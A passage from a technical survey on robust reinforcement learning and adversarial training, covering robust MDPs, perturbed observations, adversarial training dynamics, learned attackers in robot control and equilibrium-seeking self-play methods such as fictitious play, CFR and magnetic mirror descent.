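Other sets link the transition probabilities of different states. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) discusses r-rectangular sets, in which all transition probabilities are combinations of $r$ shared factors and nature chooses the factors. For example, a factor for bad weather could affect every road in a region. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) obtains narrower sets by describing the uncertainty indirectly instead of giving each transition its own range.

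*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) starts from a set of possible transition probabilities that are linked across states, and builds several rectangular sets that contain it. A guarantee for any of these larger sets also holds for the original. The designer can choose how much pessimism to accept in exchange for faster computation. One version requires solving a linear program for every state and action in each round, while another gives each probability its own interval and needs only a quick search.

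The gains from this approach seem limited. Grand-Clément and Si found that when a non-rectangular set works with Bellman equations, it gives essentially the same assessment of a policy as a rectangular one. A less pessimistic answer therefore requires a smaller rectangular set or harder computation. A smaller set excludes more attacks, so the designer needs a good reason to believe that the attacker can't use them. A shared budget makes sense for an attacker with limited resources, but not having seen a type of attack before is a much weaker reason to exclude it.

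### Perturbed observations

An evasion attack changes what the policy sees and leaves the world itself alone. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, model this as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. When the true state is $s$, the adversary shows the policy some state $\hat{s}$ from an allowed set $B(s)$, such as all images that differ from the true one by at most a small amount per pixel. The policy reacts to $\hat{s}$, but the world moves on from $s$. The worst-case value of a fixed policy satisfies

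$$V(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \; \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

Repeated backups solve this equation, but finding the best policy is harder. The policy must act the same way in every state that the adversary disguises as $\hat{s}$, so it can't choose the best action for each true state separately.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with three states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.99. The ordinary optimal policy earns 1 at every step, for a total discounted value of 100. If the adversary can show the policy any state in place of the true one, it can make the policy choose the wrong action every time, and the value falls to 0. A policy that ignores its observations and chooses each action with equal probability has a value of 50 from every state, with or without the adversary.

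A policy that always takes the first action is worth 100 from the second and third states but 0 from the first. Only this policy is sure to earn 100 from the second state, so no policy can do that and also match the 50 that flipping a coin earns from the first state. An optimal policy, meaning one that is best from every state, may therefore not exist among policies that react only to the current observation. Designers who know where the system starts can still look for the best policy from that state.

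Zhang and colleagues also bound how much an adversary can cost a policy. The loss is at most $\alpha$ times the largest change, in total variation, that an allowed perturbation can cause in the policy's action probabilities, with

$$\alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] \max |R|$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is 19,802. With these values the loss can't exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if the probabilities change by less than about half a percentage point. The bound is mainly useful for suggesting a training method that penalises policies whose actions change a lot under small perturbations.

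For some policies trained this way, Zhang and colleagues could certify individual actions. Their method computes limits on the network's outputs that hold for all of $B(s)$ at once. If the chosen action still has the highest score in the worst case, no allowed perturbation can change it. They tested this on four Atari games, with changes of up to 1/255 of the brightness range per pixel:

| Game | Score without attack | Score under attack | Certified actions |
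|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Freeway | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,235 | 1,235 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 44,638 | 44,678 | 47.5% |

Under attack, an ordinary Pong policy's score fell from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst. In RoadRunner the attack did no harm, but more than half of the actions had no certificate. The missing certificates don't prove that a stronger attack exists, because the computed limits can be too loose. A Pong policy trained with a different version of the penalty also scored 21 under attack, although none of its actions had a certificate.

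In the Pong games tested, certifying every action also certifies the score. Zhang and colleagues say certifying the score is impossible for most reinforcement learning tasks because the dynamics and rewards are too complex. A single changed action can lead to states the policy would otherwise never have reached, and the method would have to cover everything that might follow. A classifier makes one decision per input, so its certified error rate is much easier to compute. A certificate covers only $B(s)$, so the Pong result doesn't rule out a successful attack that changes pixels by 2/255.

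Without certificates, the results depend on the attacks used. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best attack reduced an ordinary policy's reward from 3,168 to 733. The penalty raised the reward under attack to between 1,224 and 1,403, depending on the version. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) says that such policies were not robust enough against later attacks that planned for long-term damage, and that this led researchers to train policies against learned adversaries.

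Nakanishi and colleagues also make the adversary less extreme by penalising it for departing from a reference distribution, such as uniform random noise within the allowed range. A large penalty keeps the perturbations used in training close to random noise, and a small one lets them approach the worst case. Real attackers face no such penalty, so developers still need to test these policies against the strongest perturbations in the range.

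## Adversarial training and why it may not settle

Robust optimisation needs the worst case over the set of threats, which for a neural network is usually too hard to compute. Adversarial training uses the worst case that a search can find against the current model instead. Madry, Makelov and colleagues gave the method its standard form in 2018, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, with the objective

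$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \ell\big(\pi_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is a change to the input $x$, and the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed. For images, the budget usually limits how much the brightness of each pixel can change. The training program repeats four steps:

1. It takes a batch of training examples.
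2. It changes each input in small steps that raise the model's loss. If a step goes over the budget, it moves back to the nearest allowed input. This search is known as projected gradient descent.
3. It adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss on the changed inputs.
4. It takes the next batch and attacks the updated model.

### What an imperfect search leaves open

The inner maximisation is usually NP-hard, as Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) note in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*. A search for the worst perturbation therefore gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, just as a trained exploiter gives only a lower bound on exploitability. Training may lower that bound without removing the perturbations that cause high loss.

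Better predictions of how people will respond to a classifier can make adversarial training more effective. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) compares gradient descent with another method for predicting how people will change their features to get accepted. The other method found more people who could fool the classifier, and classifiers trained against its predictions were consistently more robust.

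Counting errors gives no useful gradient, so attacks usually maximise a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Even a perfect search for the highest loss can miss errors because, as Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) show in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, a higher loss doesn't have to mean an error. Suppose there are ten classes. One perturbation leaves the correct class with a probability of 11%, one wrong class with 9% and the other eight with 10% each. The model is still right, but its loss is 2.2. Another perturbation gives the correct class 49% and a wrong class 51%, so the model is wrong, but its loss is only 0.7. An attack that maximises the loss will choose the first perturbation and miss the error.

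Robey and colleagues' solution has the attacker maximise the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. This difference is positive exactly when the model prefers that wrong class. The attacker searches once for each wrong class and keeps the best result, while the defender still minimises cross-entropy. They call this a non-zero-sum game because the two sides optimise different quantities, although the underlying contest over errors is still zero-sum.

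On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the method was about as robust as ordinary adversarial training. Its main advantage was avoiding robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack falls on new images while it keeps rising on the training images. The new search also relies on gradient steps, so it can still miss the worst case.

### A weight that keeps changing sign

Adversarial training can fail even when both sides solve their problems perfectly. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) prove this for a linear classifier in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and answers with the sign of the total. The label $y$ is +1 or −1, and feature $i$ has a mean of $\mu_i$ in the positive class and $-\mu_i$ in the negative class. The attacker can shift every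 feature by up to $\varepsilon$, and its best attack shifts each one against its weight:

$$\delta_i = -y\,\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w_i)$$

In each round, the attacker finds this attack and the defender then fits the best classifier to the attacked data.

If a feature has a positive weight and a mean of 0.1 in the positive class, an attack with a budget of 0.3 lowers that mean to −0.2. Low values in the attacked data then indicate the positive class, so retraining makes the weight negative. The next attack starts again from the original data and raises the feature by 0.3, to a mean of 0.4. Retraining makes the weight positive again, and the cycle repeats, much as the guard in the two-site game kept switching sites. This happens to any feature whose mean is smaller than the budget. A feature with a mean of 0.5 still has a mean of 0.2 under attack, so its weight stays positive.

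At equilibrium, the attacker shifts the weak feature by only 0.1, which makes its mean zero in both classes. The feature then doesn't help the classifier, which gives it a weight of zero, so the attacker can't gain by shifting it further. Balcan and colleagues prove that their game always has an equilibrium, and that every equilibrium has the same classifier, which gives no weight to features of this kind.

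The defender can find this classifier by allowing for the attack while choosing the weights. Putting the formula for the best attack into the loss gives

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\; 1 - y\,w^{\top}x + \varepsilon \textstyle\sum_i |w_i|\big)\Big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i w_i^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. Raising the weak feature's weight from zero to 0.01 improves the term $y\,w^{\top}x$ by an average of 0.001, but the attack costs 0.003, so the weight stays at zero.

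Balcan and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial data with one strong feature, which matched the label 70% of the time, and about 2,000 weak ones. Alternating training produced a classifier with 100% accuracy without an attack and 0% under attack. The classifier trained on the combined formula had 70% accuracy in both cases. Robustness lowered accuracy without an attack by 30 percentage points because the weak features were very informative when nobody tampered with them.

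They also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones. After ten rounds, accuracy under attack was about 20% with alternating training and 80% with the combined formula. But the gap disappeared when the defender took only one gradient step per round instead of five. This makes sense because the combined formula has the same gradient as the ordinary loss on data attacked at the current weights. The two methods differ only when the defender takes further steps against an attack that is out of date.

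Adversarial training of image classifiers usually updates the classifier once per attack, so the proof applies less to it than to methods that train each side for a long time before switching. The nine rounds of adversarial training in Go alternated between long training runs in this way, as do many methods for robot control.

*No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping-Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) reports that training did not converge when each side trained fully against a frozen opponent. Its defender learns to detect eavesdropping on a quantum communication link. The paper also describes ways to tell a real cycle from training noise. In a real cycle, a high detection rate tends to follow a low one. Retraining one side several times against the same frozen opponent shows how much the results vary by chance.

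### When an equilibrium exists

Balcan and colleagues' result seems to contradict an earlier one. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) prove in *Randomization matters* that a deterministic classifier and a deterministic attacker have no equilibrium if the attacker incurs a small penalty for perturbing examples.

When the attacker is penalized for moving examples, it moves only those close enough to the classifier's boundary to change the answer. Suppose it pushes the nearby positive examples across. The strip they came from then contains only negative examples, so the classifier does best to label the whole strip negative. The classifier would now get those positive examples wrong even if the attacker left them alone, so the attacker incurs the penalty for moving them without gaining anything. It changes its attack, and the classifier has to respond again.

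The two results differ in whether the attacker is penalised for pointless attacks. Without the penalty, Pinot and colleagues find what they call a trivial equilibrium, in which the attacker pushes every example towards the boundary even when this changes nothing. Balcan and colleagues' equilibrium requires there to be no penalty, because the attacker has to keep shifting a feature that the classifier ignores. If the shift were penalised at all, the attacker would stop, the feature would become informative again and the classifier would start to use it.

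A game without such an equilibrium can still have a deterministic strategy with the best worst case, such as always guarding A in the two-site game. But alternating training has no pair of deterministic strategies to settle on.

Randomising restores the equilibrium. In an example from Meunier and colleagues, half the data points are negative and sit at 0 on a line, and the positive ones are split evenly between −1 and 1. The attacker can move each point by up to 1. One classifier answers "positive" only to the left of −½, and the other only to the right of ½. Under attack, either classifier used alone gets every point wrong. If the defender chooses between them by tossing a coin, the attacker can still fool both on the positive points by moving them to 0. But it has to move each negative point either left or right, which fools only one of the two, so the error rate falls to ¾. The attacker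 must randomise too, because if it always moved the negative points to the right, the defender could use only the first classifier and cut the error rate to ½.

Mixing helps here because the defender has only these two classifiers. A classifier that always answered "negative" would have an error rate of ½ against any attack. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) cites a proof that, with two classes, some deterministic classifier is always optimal in the game without costs. It also gives an example with three classes where the robust classifier must choose each class with probability ⅓ at one input point. Pinot and colleagues prove that a mixture can beat any deterministic classifier in the game with costs.

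Meunier and colleagues prove that the minimax theorem extends to this game when both sides can randomise, under mild conditions on the loss. The game then has strategies as close to equilibrium as desired, and an exact equilibrium exists if, for example, the defender randomises over a finite set of classifiers.

In practice, the gains from mixing have varied. On CIFAR-10, Pinot and colleagues' mixture of two networks classified 55% of images correctly under an attack adapted to it, compared with 42% for ordinary adversarial training. Meunier and colleagues' mixtures improved on a single adversarially trained network by just over 1%. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. The two papers used different attacks, so these gains aren't directly comparable.

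Training is also not guaranteed to find the equilibrium. In *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) update the networks and their probabilities together, shifting probability towards networks with lower losses under attack. They prove that an idealised version of this method, which changes continuously over time, converges to an equilibrium. The proof doesn't cover the program they ran, which takes discrete steps and mixes a fixed number of networks.

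### Learned attackers in robot control

A robot's policy makes many decisions in a row, so an attacker may do more harm by planning ahead. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which Pinto, Davidson and colleagues introduced in 2017, the attacker is a second policy that disturbs the robot in simulation, for example by pushing it. The robot's policy $\pi$ and the attacker's policy $\sigma$ play a zero-sum game:

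$$\max_\pi \; \min_\sigma \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t, b_t)\right]$$

where $a_t$ is the robot's action and $b_t$ the attacker's. Developers usually train one policy while the other stays fixed, then swap.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues applied the same idea in 2021 to attackers who change what the policy observes. Nakanishi and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a robot that must cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wider one that is safer in fog. Training against an attacker who plans ahead can teach the robot to take the wider bridge in fog, but a penalty that only keeps its actions steady when its observations change slightly may not.

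Training a second policy roughly doubles the amount of simulation. The attacker's task is also harder than the robot's when there are many observations to change. Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, has 111 observed quantities but only 8 action dimensions. A later variant therefore has the attacker choose a bad action for the robot, then searches for a change in the observations that pushes the robot towards that action.

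Nakanishi and colleagues' method, virtual alternating training, avoids training the attacker separately. The robot's policy already comes with estimates of the future reward from each action. The method uses these to predict which false observations would do the most harm, then trains the policy on those observations.

They tested each policy against several attacks and recorded its lowest average reward. The table shows the best result among the versions of each method:

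| Simulated robot | Steadiness penalty only | Alternating training | Virtual alternating training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,839 | 3,504 | 4,647 |
| Hopper | 2,947 | 3,198 | 3,212 |
| Walker2d | 5,180 | 2,359 | 4,981 |
| Ant | 3,196 | 2,700 | 2,757 |

The virtual method did better than ordinary alternating training on all four robots, with a seventh to an eleventh of the simulation steps. It needed fewer steps partly because its learning algorithm needs less data than the one in most versions of alternating training. But the penalty alone did best on Walker2d and Ant, so training against an attacker who plans ahead doesn't always help. Nakanishi and colleagues suspect that alternating training struggles because the robot and the attacker have to improve at a balanced pace.

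*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) reduces the simulation needed by reusing episodes recorded without an attack. The method estimates how likely each recorded action would have been if an attacker had distorted the observations, then gives more weight to episodes that an attack makes more likely. If an attack halves the probability of each of three actions in a row, the episode's weight falls to an eighth. Over long episodes the weights can become tiny or enormous, so the method works on short stretches and raises the attack budget gradually.

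### What to reward the attacker for

An attacker that is too strong can ruin training. In Wu, Zhang and colleagues' *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), an attacker who minimised the robot's reward kept knocking over a simulated walker, which then learned little about walking. They changed the attacker's reward to

$$r_{\text{attacker}} = -\big(r_{\text{robot}} + R(s)\big)$$

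where $R(s)$ grows as the robot gets closer to falling. The attacker now loses reward when the robot is already in trouble, so it holds back. Doing the opposite, and strengthening attacks on an unstable robot, made training much less stable.

After training, each policy was frozen and an attacker was trained against it. The walker scored 300 with the full method, which also makes the robot's reward estimates more consistent, and 258 with ordinary robust adversarial reinforcement learning. The standard deviations over five training runs were 47 and 50, so the improvement is uncertain.

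An attacker can also be too weak. *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) argues that an attacker in a zero-sum game may stop improving, so that the robot overfits to weak attacks. The paper's attacker earns its own reward for making the robot fall, tilt or spin, and also tries to lower the robot's reward. The argument resembles Robey and colleagues' point about cross-entropy, because a disturbance can lower the robot's total reward without making it fall. Each moment of attack also reduces the attacker's reward, so it learns to wait for vulnerable moments such as the robot's first step onto a staircase.

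They tested the trained policy on a real humanoid robot, with 20 attempts on each type of terrain. Compared with domain randomisation, which varies the simulated conditions at random during training, the new policy raised the success rate from 45% to 85% on stairs and from 55% to 90% on slopes. These are large gains, but no experiment isolates the effect of the attacker's separate reward. Stairs and slopes don't adapt to the robot, so the results are better evidence of robustness to difficult conditions than to an intelligent opponent.

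*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) makes the opposite choice and rewards the attacker for lowering the driver's whole reward. The attacker controls other traffic in a driving simulator. According to the paper, attackers that only try to cause collisions miss failures such as stalling at a junction or leaving the road, so the driver overfits to a few kinds of crash. The best reward for the attacker probably depends on whether one type of failure matters far more than the rest.

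### Overfitting to the attacks seen

A policy can learn to stop the attacks it was trained on without becoming robust to others, as happened after the nine rounds of training in Go. Testing policies on attacks produced by other training methods is one way to check for this.

The driving paper did this in five test environments and averaged the results over six learning algorithms. Its drivers crashed in 24.0% of scenarios on average, compared with 27.9% for drivers trained with CAT, an earlier method for generating dangerous traffic, and 32.0% for drivers trained only on recorded traffic. The comparison of two attack methods is more informative about overfitting:

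| Crash rate | Under CAT's attacks | Under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers trained with CAT | 31.3% | 33.2% |
| Drivers trained with the new method | 27.1% | 28.9% |

The crash rates give little sign that CAT's drivers had overfitted to CAT's attacks. Those drivers crashed slightly more often under the new attacks than under CAT's, but so did drivers trained on the new attacks, by almost the same margin. The simplest explanation is that the new attacks are a little harder for both groups. The new method does seem to produce safer drivers.

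A policy can also look robust in tests because the attacker was poorly chosen. In Nakanishi and colleagues' experiments, one Walker2d policy trained with the steadiness penalty scored 4,101 against a learned attacker. A second attacker of the same type, trained with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, reduced the policy's score to 293.

Andam and colleagues found that the attacker settings most damaging to one policy often do little damage to another. They therefore trained 2,328 attackers against each policy, whereas earlier papers typically used 30 to 200. With only a few attackers, a new defence can look better than an old one just because researchers have had more time to tune attacks against the old one.

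## Training methods that aim at an equilibrium

Alternating training can cycle because each side responds only to the other's latest version. Equilibrium-based methods change what each side responds to, or limit how much its policy changes, so that play approaches a Nash equilibrium. Many of them have convergence proofs for two-player zero-sum games, but the proofs rarely cover the neural networks that developers train in practice.

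### Why plain self-play can spiral outwards

In plain self-play, a policy trains only against its current self, or two policies train against each other's current versions. Taking small steps instead of jumping to a best response doesn't prevent cycling. In the two-site game, let $p$ be the probability of guarding A and $q$ the probability of attacking A, so the defender's expected loss is $p + 2q - 3pq$. If both sides take a gradient step of size $\eta$, the probabilities change to

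$$p + \eta(3q - 1) \quad\text{and}\quad q + \eta(2 - 3p)$$

At the equilibrium, $p = \tfrac23$ and $q = \tfrac13$, both brackets are zero, so neither probability changes. From anywhere else, each step multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1 + 9\eta^2}$, which is more than 1. With $\eta = 0.1$, the pair circles the equilibrium about once every 22 steps and ends each circle about 2.5 times as far away, until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1. A smaller $\eta$ slows this outward spiral but does not reverse it.

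### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player best-responds to the opponent's average play so far. If $\bar{x}_t$ and $\bar{y}_t$ are the two players' average strategies after $t$ rounds, the first player's average changes by

$$\bar{x}_t = \bar{x}_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{t}\big(\text{BR}(\bar{y}_{t-1}) - \bar{x}_{t-1}\big)$$

and the second player's changes in the same way. In the two-site game, the defender guards A if more than a third of past attacks went there. The attacker goes to A if the guard has been there less than two thirds of the time. Suppose both start at A and repeat their last choice when there is a tie:

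| Round | Guard at | Attack on | Share of guarding at A | Share of attacks on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | A | B | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | A | B | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 4 | A | B | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 5 | B | B | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 6 | B | B | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 7 | B | B | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| 8 | B | A | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 20 | A | B | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 100 | A | B | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | A | B | 0.70 | 0.34 |

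The shares swing around 2/3 and 1/3 by slowly shrinking amounts. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages approach an equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game, but the individual choices never settle. In round 1,000 the defender still picks a single site, and keeping to that choice would leave the defender as exploitable as in round 1.

To play the average strategy in a game with many moves, a player draws one of its past policies at random before the game and follows it to the end. With neural networks, this means either storing every past policy or training another network to imitate the mixture, as neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) does. Finding the best response takes more computation. Rudolph and colleagues point out that each round requires solving an entire reinforcement learning problem, and fictitious play can need a great many rounds.

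### Double oracle, PSRO and leagues

The double oracle method tries to get more out of each best response by choosing the weights on past policies, where fictitious play gives them all the same weight:

1. It starts with one or more policies for each side.
2. It works out the payoff for every pair of policies, which gives a small matrix game.
3. It solves that game for an equilibrium.
4. It finds a best response to each side's equilibrium mixture and adds it to the matrix.
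5. It stops when neither best response improves on the mixtures.

Suppose the two-site matrix starts with only "guard A" and "attack A". The attacker's best response to a guard at A is to attack B, so the method adds "attack B". The attacker now prefers B, so the defender's best response is to guard B, and the method adds that too. The matrix now contains every strategy in the game, and its solution is exactly 2/3 and 1/3. Fictitious play had not reached this exact solution after 1,000 rounds.

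Zhang and Sandholm proved in 2024 that the method can need exponentially many rounds in larger games. Until the matrix contains the right attacks, its equilibrium can also be badly exploitable in the full game. In the example, always guarding A looked perfect until the matrix included the attacker's second strategy.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), introduced in 2017, replace exact best responses with policies trained by reinforcement learning, and estimate payoffs by playing games. PSRO can therefore stop too early, because training may fail to find a policy that beats the current mixture even when one exists.

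League training, which DeepMind used for its StarCraft II program AlphaStar, is a more elaborate way to choose opponents. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms to Foundation Models*, describes its three kinds of agents. Main agents train against themselves and earlier members of the league. Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the main agents, and league exploiters do the same for the league as a whole. League training is a practical heuristic and doesn't have the convergence guarantee of fictitious play or double oracle.

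### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Two players can also approach an equilibrium without computing any best responses, as long as both have low regret. Suppose they play $T$ rounds with total regrets $R_1$ and $R_2$. The payoffs they actually received appear in both regrets with opposite signs, so they cancel when we add the two:

$$\frac{R_1 + R_2}{T} = \max_{x} u(x, \bar{y}) - \min_{y} u(\bar{x}, y)$$

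The right-hand side is the NashConv of the two average strategies. If both players use no-regret algorithms, this NashConv goes to zero and the average strategies approach an equilibrium.

A game like poker has far too many pure strategies to track the regret for each. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in 2007, runs a small learner at every information state instead:

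1. For each action $a$ at information state $I$, it computes how much more the player would have earned by always choosing $a$ there. It weights this by the probability that chance and the opponent's play lead to $I$, and adds the result to a running total $R(I, a)$.
2. It sets the next strategy in proportion to the positive totals, or chooses evenly if there are none:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a \mid I) = \frac{\max(R(I,a),\, 0)}{\sum_{b} \max(R(I,b),\, 0)}$$

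3. It averages the strategies from all rounds, giving more weight to rounds in which the player's own choices made it more likely to reach $I$.

In the two-site game, suppose both players start with an even mix. The attacker gains 0.75 on average and would have gained 1 by always attacking A or 0.5 by always attacking B, so its totals are 0.25 for A and −0.25 for B. It therefore attacks A in round 2. The defender's totals also favour A, so the defender guards A and the attacker gains nothing, when it would have gained 1 at B. The attacker's totals are now 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B, so in round 3 it attacks A with probability 0.25.

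Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) keeps a player's regret low at each information state. This keeps regret over the whole game low, because that regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the information states. CFR generally converges faster than fictitious play or double oracle, and the strongest poker programs of the 2010s used versions of it.

The basic method has to work through the game tree, so it needs a model of the game and can't be used when the tree is too large. Versions that learn from sampled games correct for the moves they didn't sample by dividing each payoff by the probability of the moves they did sample. If ten moves each had a probability of 1/5, the payoff is multiplied by almost 10 million, and it is hard to train a neural network on numbers that vary so much. A newer variant, ESCHER, avoids this division but explores by choosing actions uniformly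 at random, so it may seldom reach the positions that matter in good play.

### Regularised policy gradients

In fictitious play and CFR, only the average policy approaches an equilibrium, and in double oracle, only the mixture over the population does. Regularised methods aim to make the final policy itself converge, which removes the need to average or store earlier policies.

They build on policy gradient methods, which raise the probability of actions that did better than expected. Magnetic mirror descent (MMD), which Sokota and colleagues published in 2023, chooses the next policy by

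$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[q(a)\big] - \alpha\, \text{KL}(\pi, \rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\, \text{KL}(\pi, \pi_t)$$

where $q(a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$ and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term favours actions with high values. The second pulls the policy towards a fixed reference policy $\rho$, called the magnet, which is often the one that chooses every action with equal probability. The third keeps each step small.

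The pull towards the magnet makes the policies spiral inwards instead of outwards, provided the step size is small enough relative to $\alpha$. They settle at a regularised equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its policy once the pull is counted. This usually isn't a Nash equilibrium. In the two-site game with an even magnet and $\alpha = 1$, the defender guards A 64% of the time and the attacker goes there 52% of the time, which gives an average exploitability of 0.12. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the defender guards A 69% of the time, the attacker goes there 36% of the time, and the average exploitability is 0.02. A weaker pull therefore makes the final policies less exploitable, but it requires smaller steps.

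One way to deal with this is to lower $\alpha$ gradually during training. Another is to keep $\alpha$ fixed, wait for the policies to settle, make the result the new magnet and start again. Here is what that does in the two-site game with $\alpha = 1$:

| Magnet updates | Guard at A | Attack on A | Average exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 64% | 52% | 0.12 |
| 2 | 73% | 48% | 0.10 |
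| 3 | 77% | 40% | 0.08 |
| 4 | 77% | 33% | 0.05 |

Yu and colleagues prove that every such update brings the strategies strictly closer to an equilibrium, as measured by a divergence such as KL, until they reach one. The proof assumes that each round is solved exactly and, for KL, that some equilibrium gives every action a positive probability. Their practical algorithm, NashPG, approximates the exact solutions with neural networks and has no such guarantee. Regularised Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), an earlier method that also keeps moving the magnet, likewise has a guarantee only if every round is solved exactly.

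### Seven algorithms in five games

MMD closely resembles algorithms that developers already use for ordinary reinforcement learning. Like MMD, the most popular of these, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), raises expected reward, usually includes a bonus for randomness and limits how much a policy changes at once. MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* recounts that researchers had long assumed methods based on game theory would clearly beat general-purpose ones when players have hidden information. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that the general methods had only looked weak because nobody had tuned them properly. For instance, MMD had worked well with a much stronger push towards randomness than is usual in single-player problems.

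One study compared seven algorithms in five games, using its own exact exploitability solvers. The games were a version of Liar's Dice and two versions each of Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, in which players can't see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 and 27 million information states. PPO, its variant PPG, and MMD were general policy gradient methods. The other algorithms were NFSP, PSRO, ESCHER and R-NaD.

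For each combination of game and algorithm, the researchers tried 50 settings with three random seeds each, then reran the best five with ten new seeds. The 7,000 training runs, of 10 million steps each, took over 345,000 CPU hours in total. The reruns matter because the best score among 50 settings is usually partly due to luck.

The three general methods had the lowest exploitability overall and were about equally good. NFSP and R-NaD matched or came close to them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO did poorly except in one version of Dark Hex, where only some runs with the same settings found an exact equilibrium. ESCHER was not competitive in any game. Matches between the trained policies gave much the same ranking.

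Rudolph and colleagues say that they haven't established their hypothesis. Four of the five games are similar. They tested only the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, although dozens of variants exist, and their search could have missed good settings. All the algorithms also seemed to keep improving after 10 million steps, so the slower ones might catch up. The general methods also had some advantage because their default setting for randomness came from the 2023 MMD paper, which had used two of the same games.

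Even so, the result undermines the idea that a low-exploitability policy requires an explicit population or regret calculation. It doesn't show that plain self-play is safe, because all three successful methods were regularised, and the amount of regularisation probably explains much of their success. Yu and colleagues suspect that R-NaD performed poorly because its update rule is less mature, not because it moves the magnet. NashPG also moves the magnet but uses standard policy gradient updates, and its exploitability was comparable to or lower than that of earlier methods on games that include Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe.

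### Removing noise from the learning signal

In *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Fan and Farina (2026) found another weakness in PPO, which matters most near an equilibrium. PPO needs to estimate each action's advantage, meaning how much better the action is than the policy's average. It normally bases this estimate on what happened later in the game, including the players' random choices.

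At the two-site equilibrium, guarding A has an advantage of zero because guarding either site gives an expected loss of 2/3. But in a single game the loss is either 0 or 1, depending on where the attacker goes, so the advantage estimate is either +2/3 or −1/3. In most single-player problems this noise fades because the policy becomes less random as it learns, but here it never fades because equilibrium policies have to stay random.

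Their method, variance-reduced policy optimisation (VRPO), trains a network to estimate the value $Q(s,a)$ of every action in every state, with access to hidden information during training. Averaging over the actions gives the state's value, $V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a)$. In its simplest form, the estimated advantage is

$$\hat{A}_t = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t) + \sum_{k \ge t} \big[\, r_k + V(s_{k+1}) - Q(s_k, a_k) \,\big]$$

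If $Q$ is exact, every term in the sum is zero, and so is the noise from later choices. If $Q$ is wrong, the sum corrects the estimate on average but adds some noise. Fan and Farina prove that the new estimate is more accurate than the usual one when $Q$ is close enough to the truth.

VRPO reduced exact exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned versions of MMD, PPG and two forms of PPO in medium-sized games, a useful but modest gain. It also beat Slumbot in no-limit hold'em without searching during play, but this is weak evidence about its own exploitability because Slumbot is easy to exploit.

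### Stratego and Generals.io

Stratego has been the main test of these methods in a game far too large for exact calculation. Each player has 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent can't see, and *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts the number of possible game states at about $10^{535}$.

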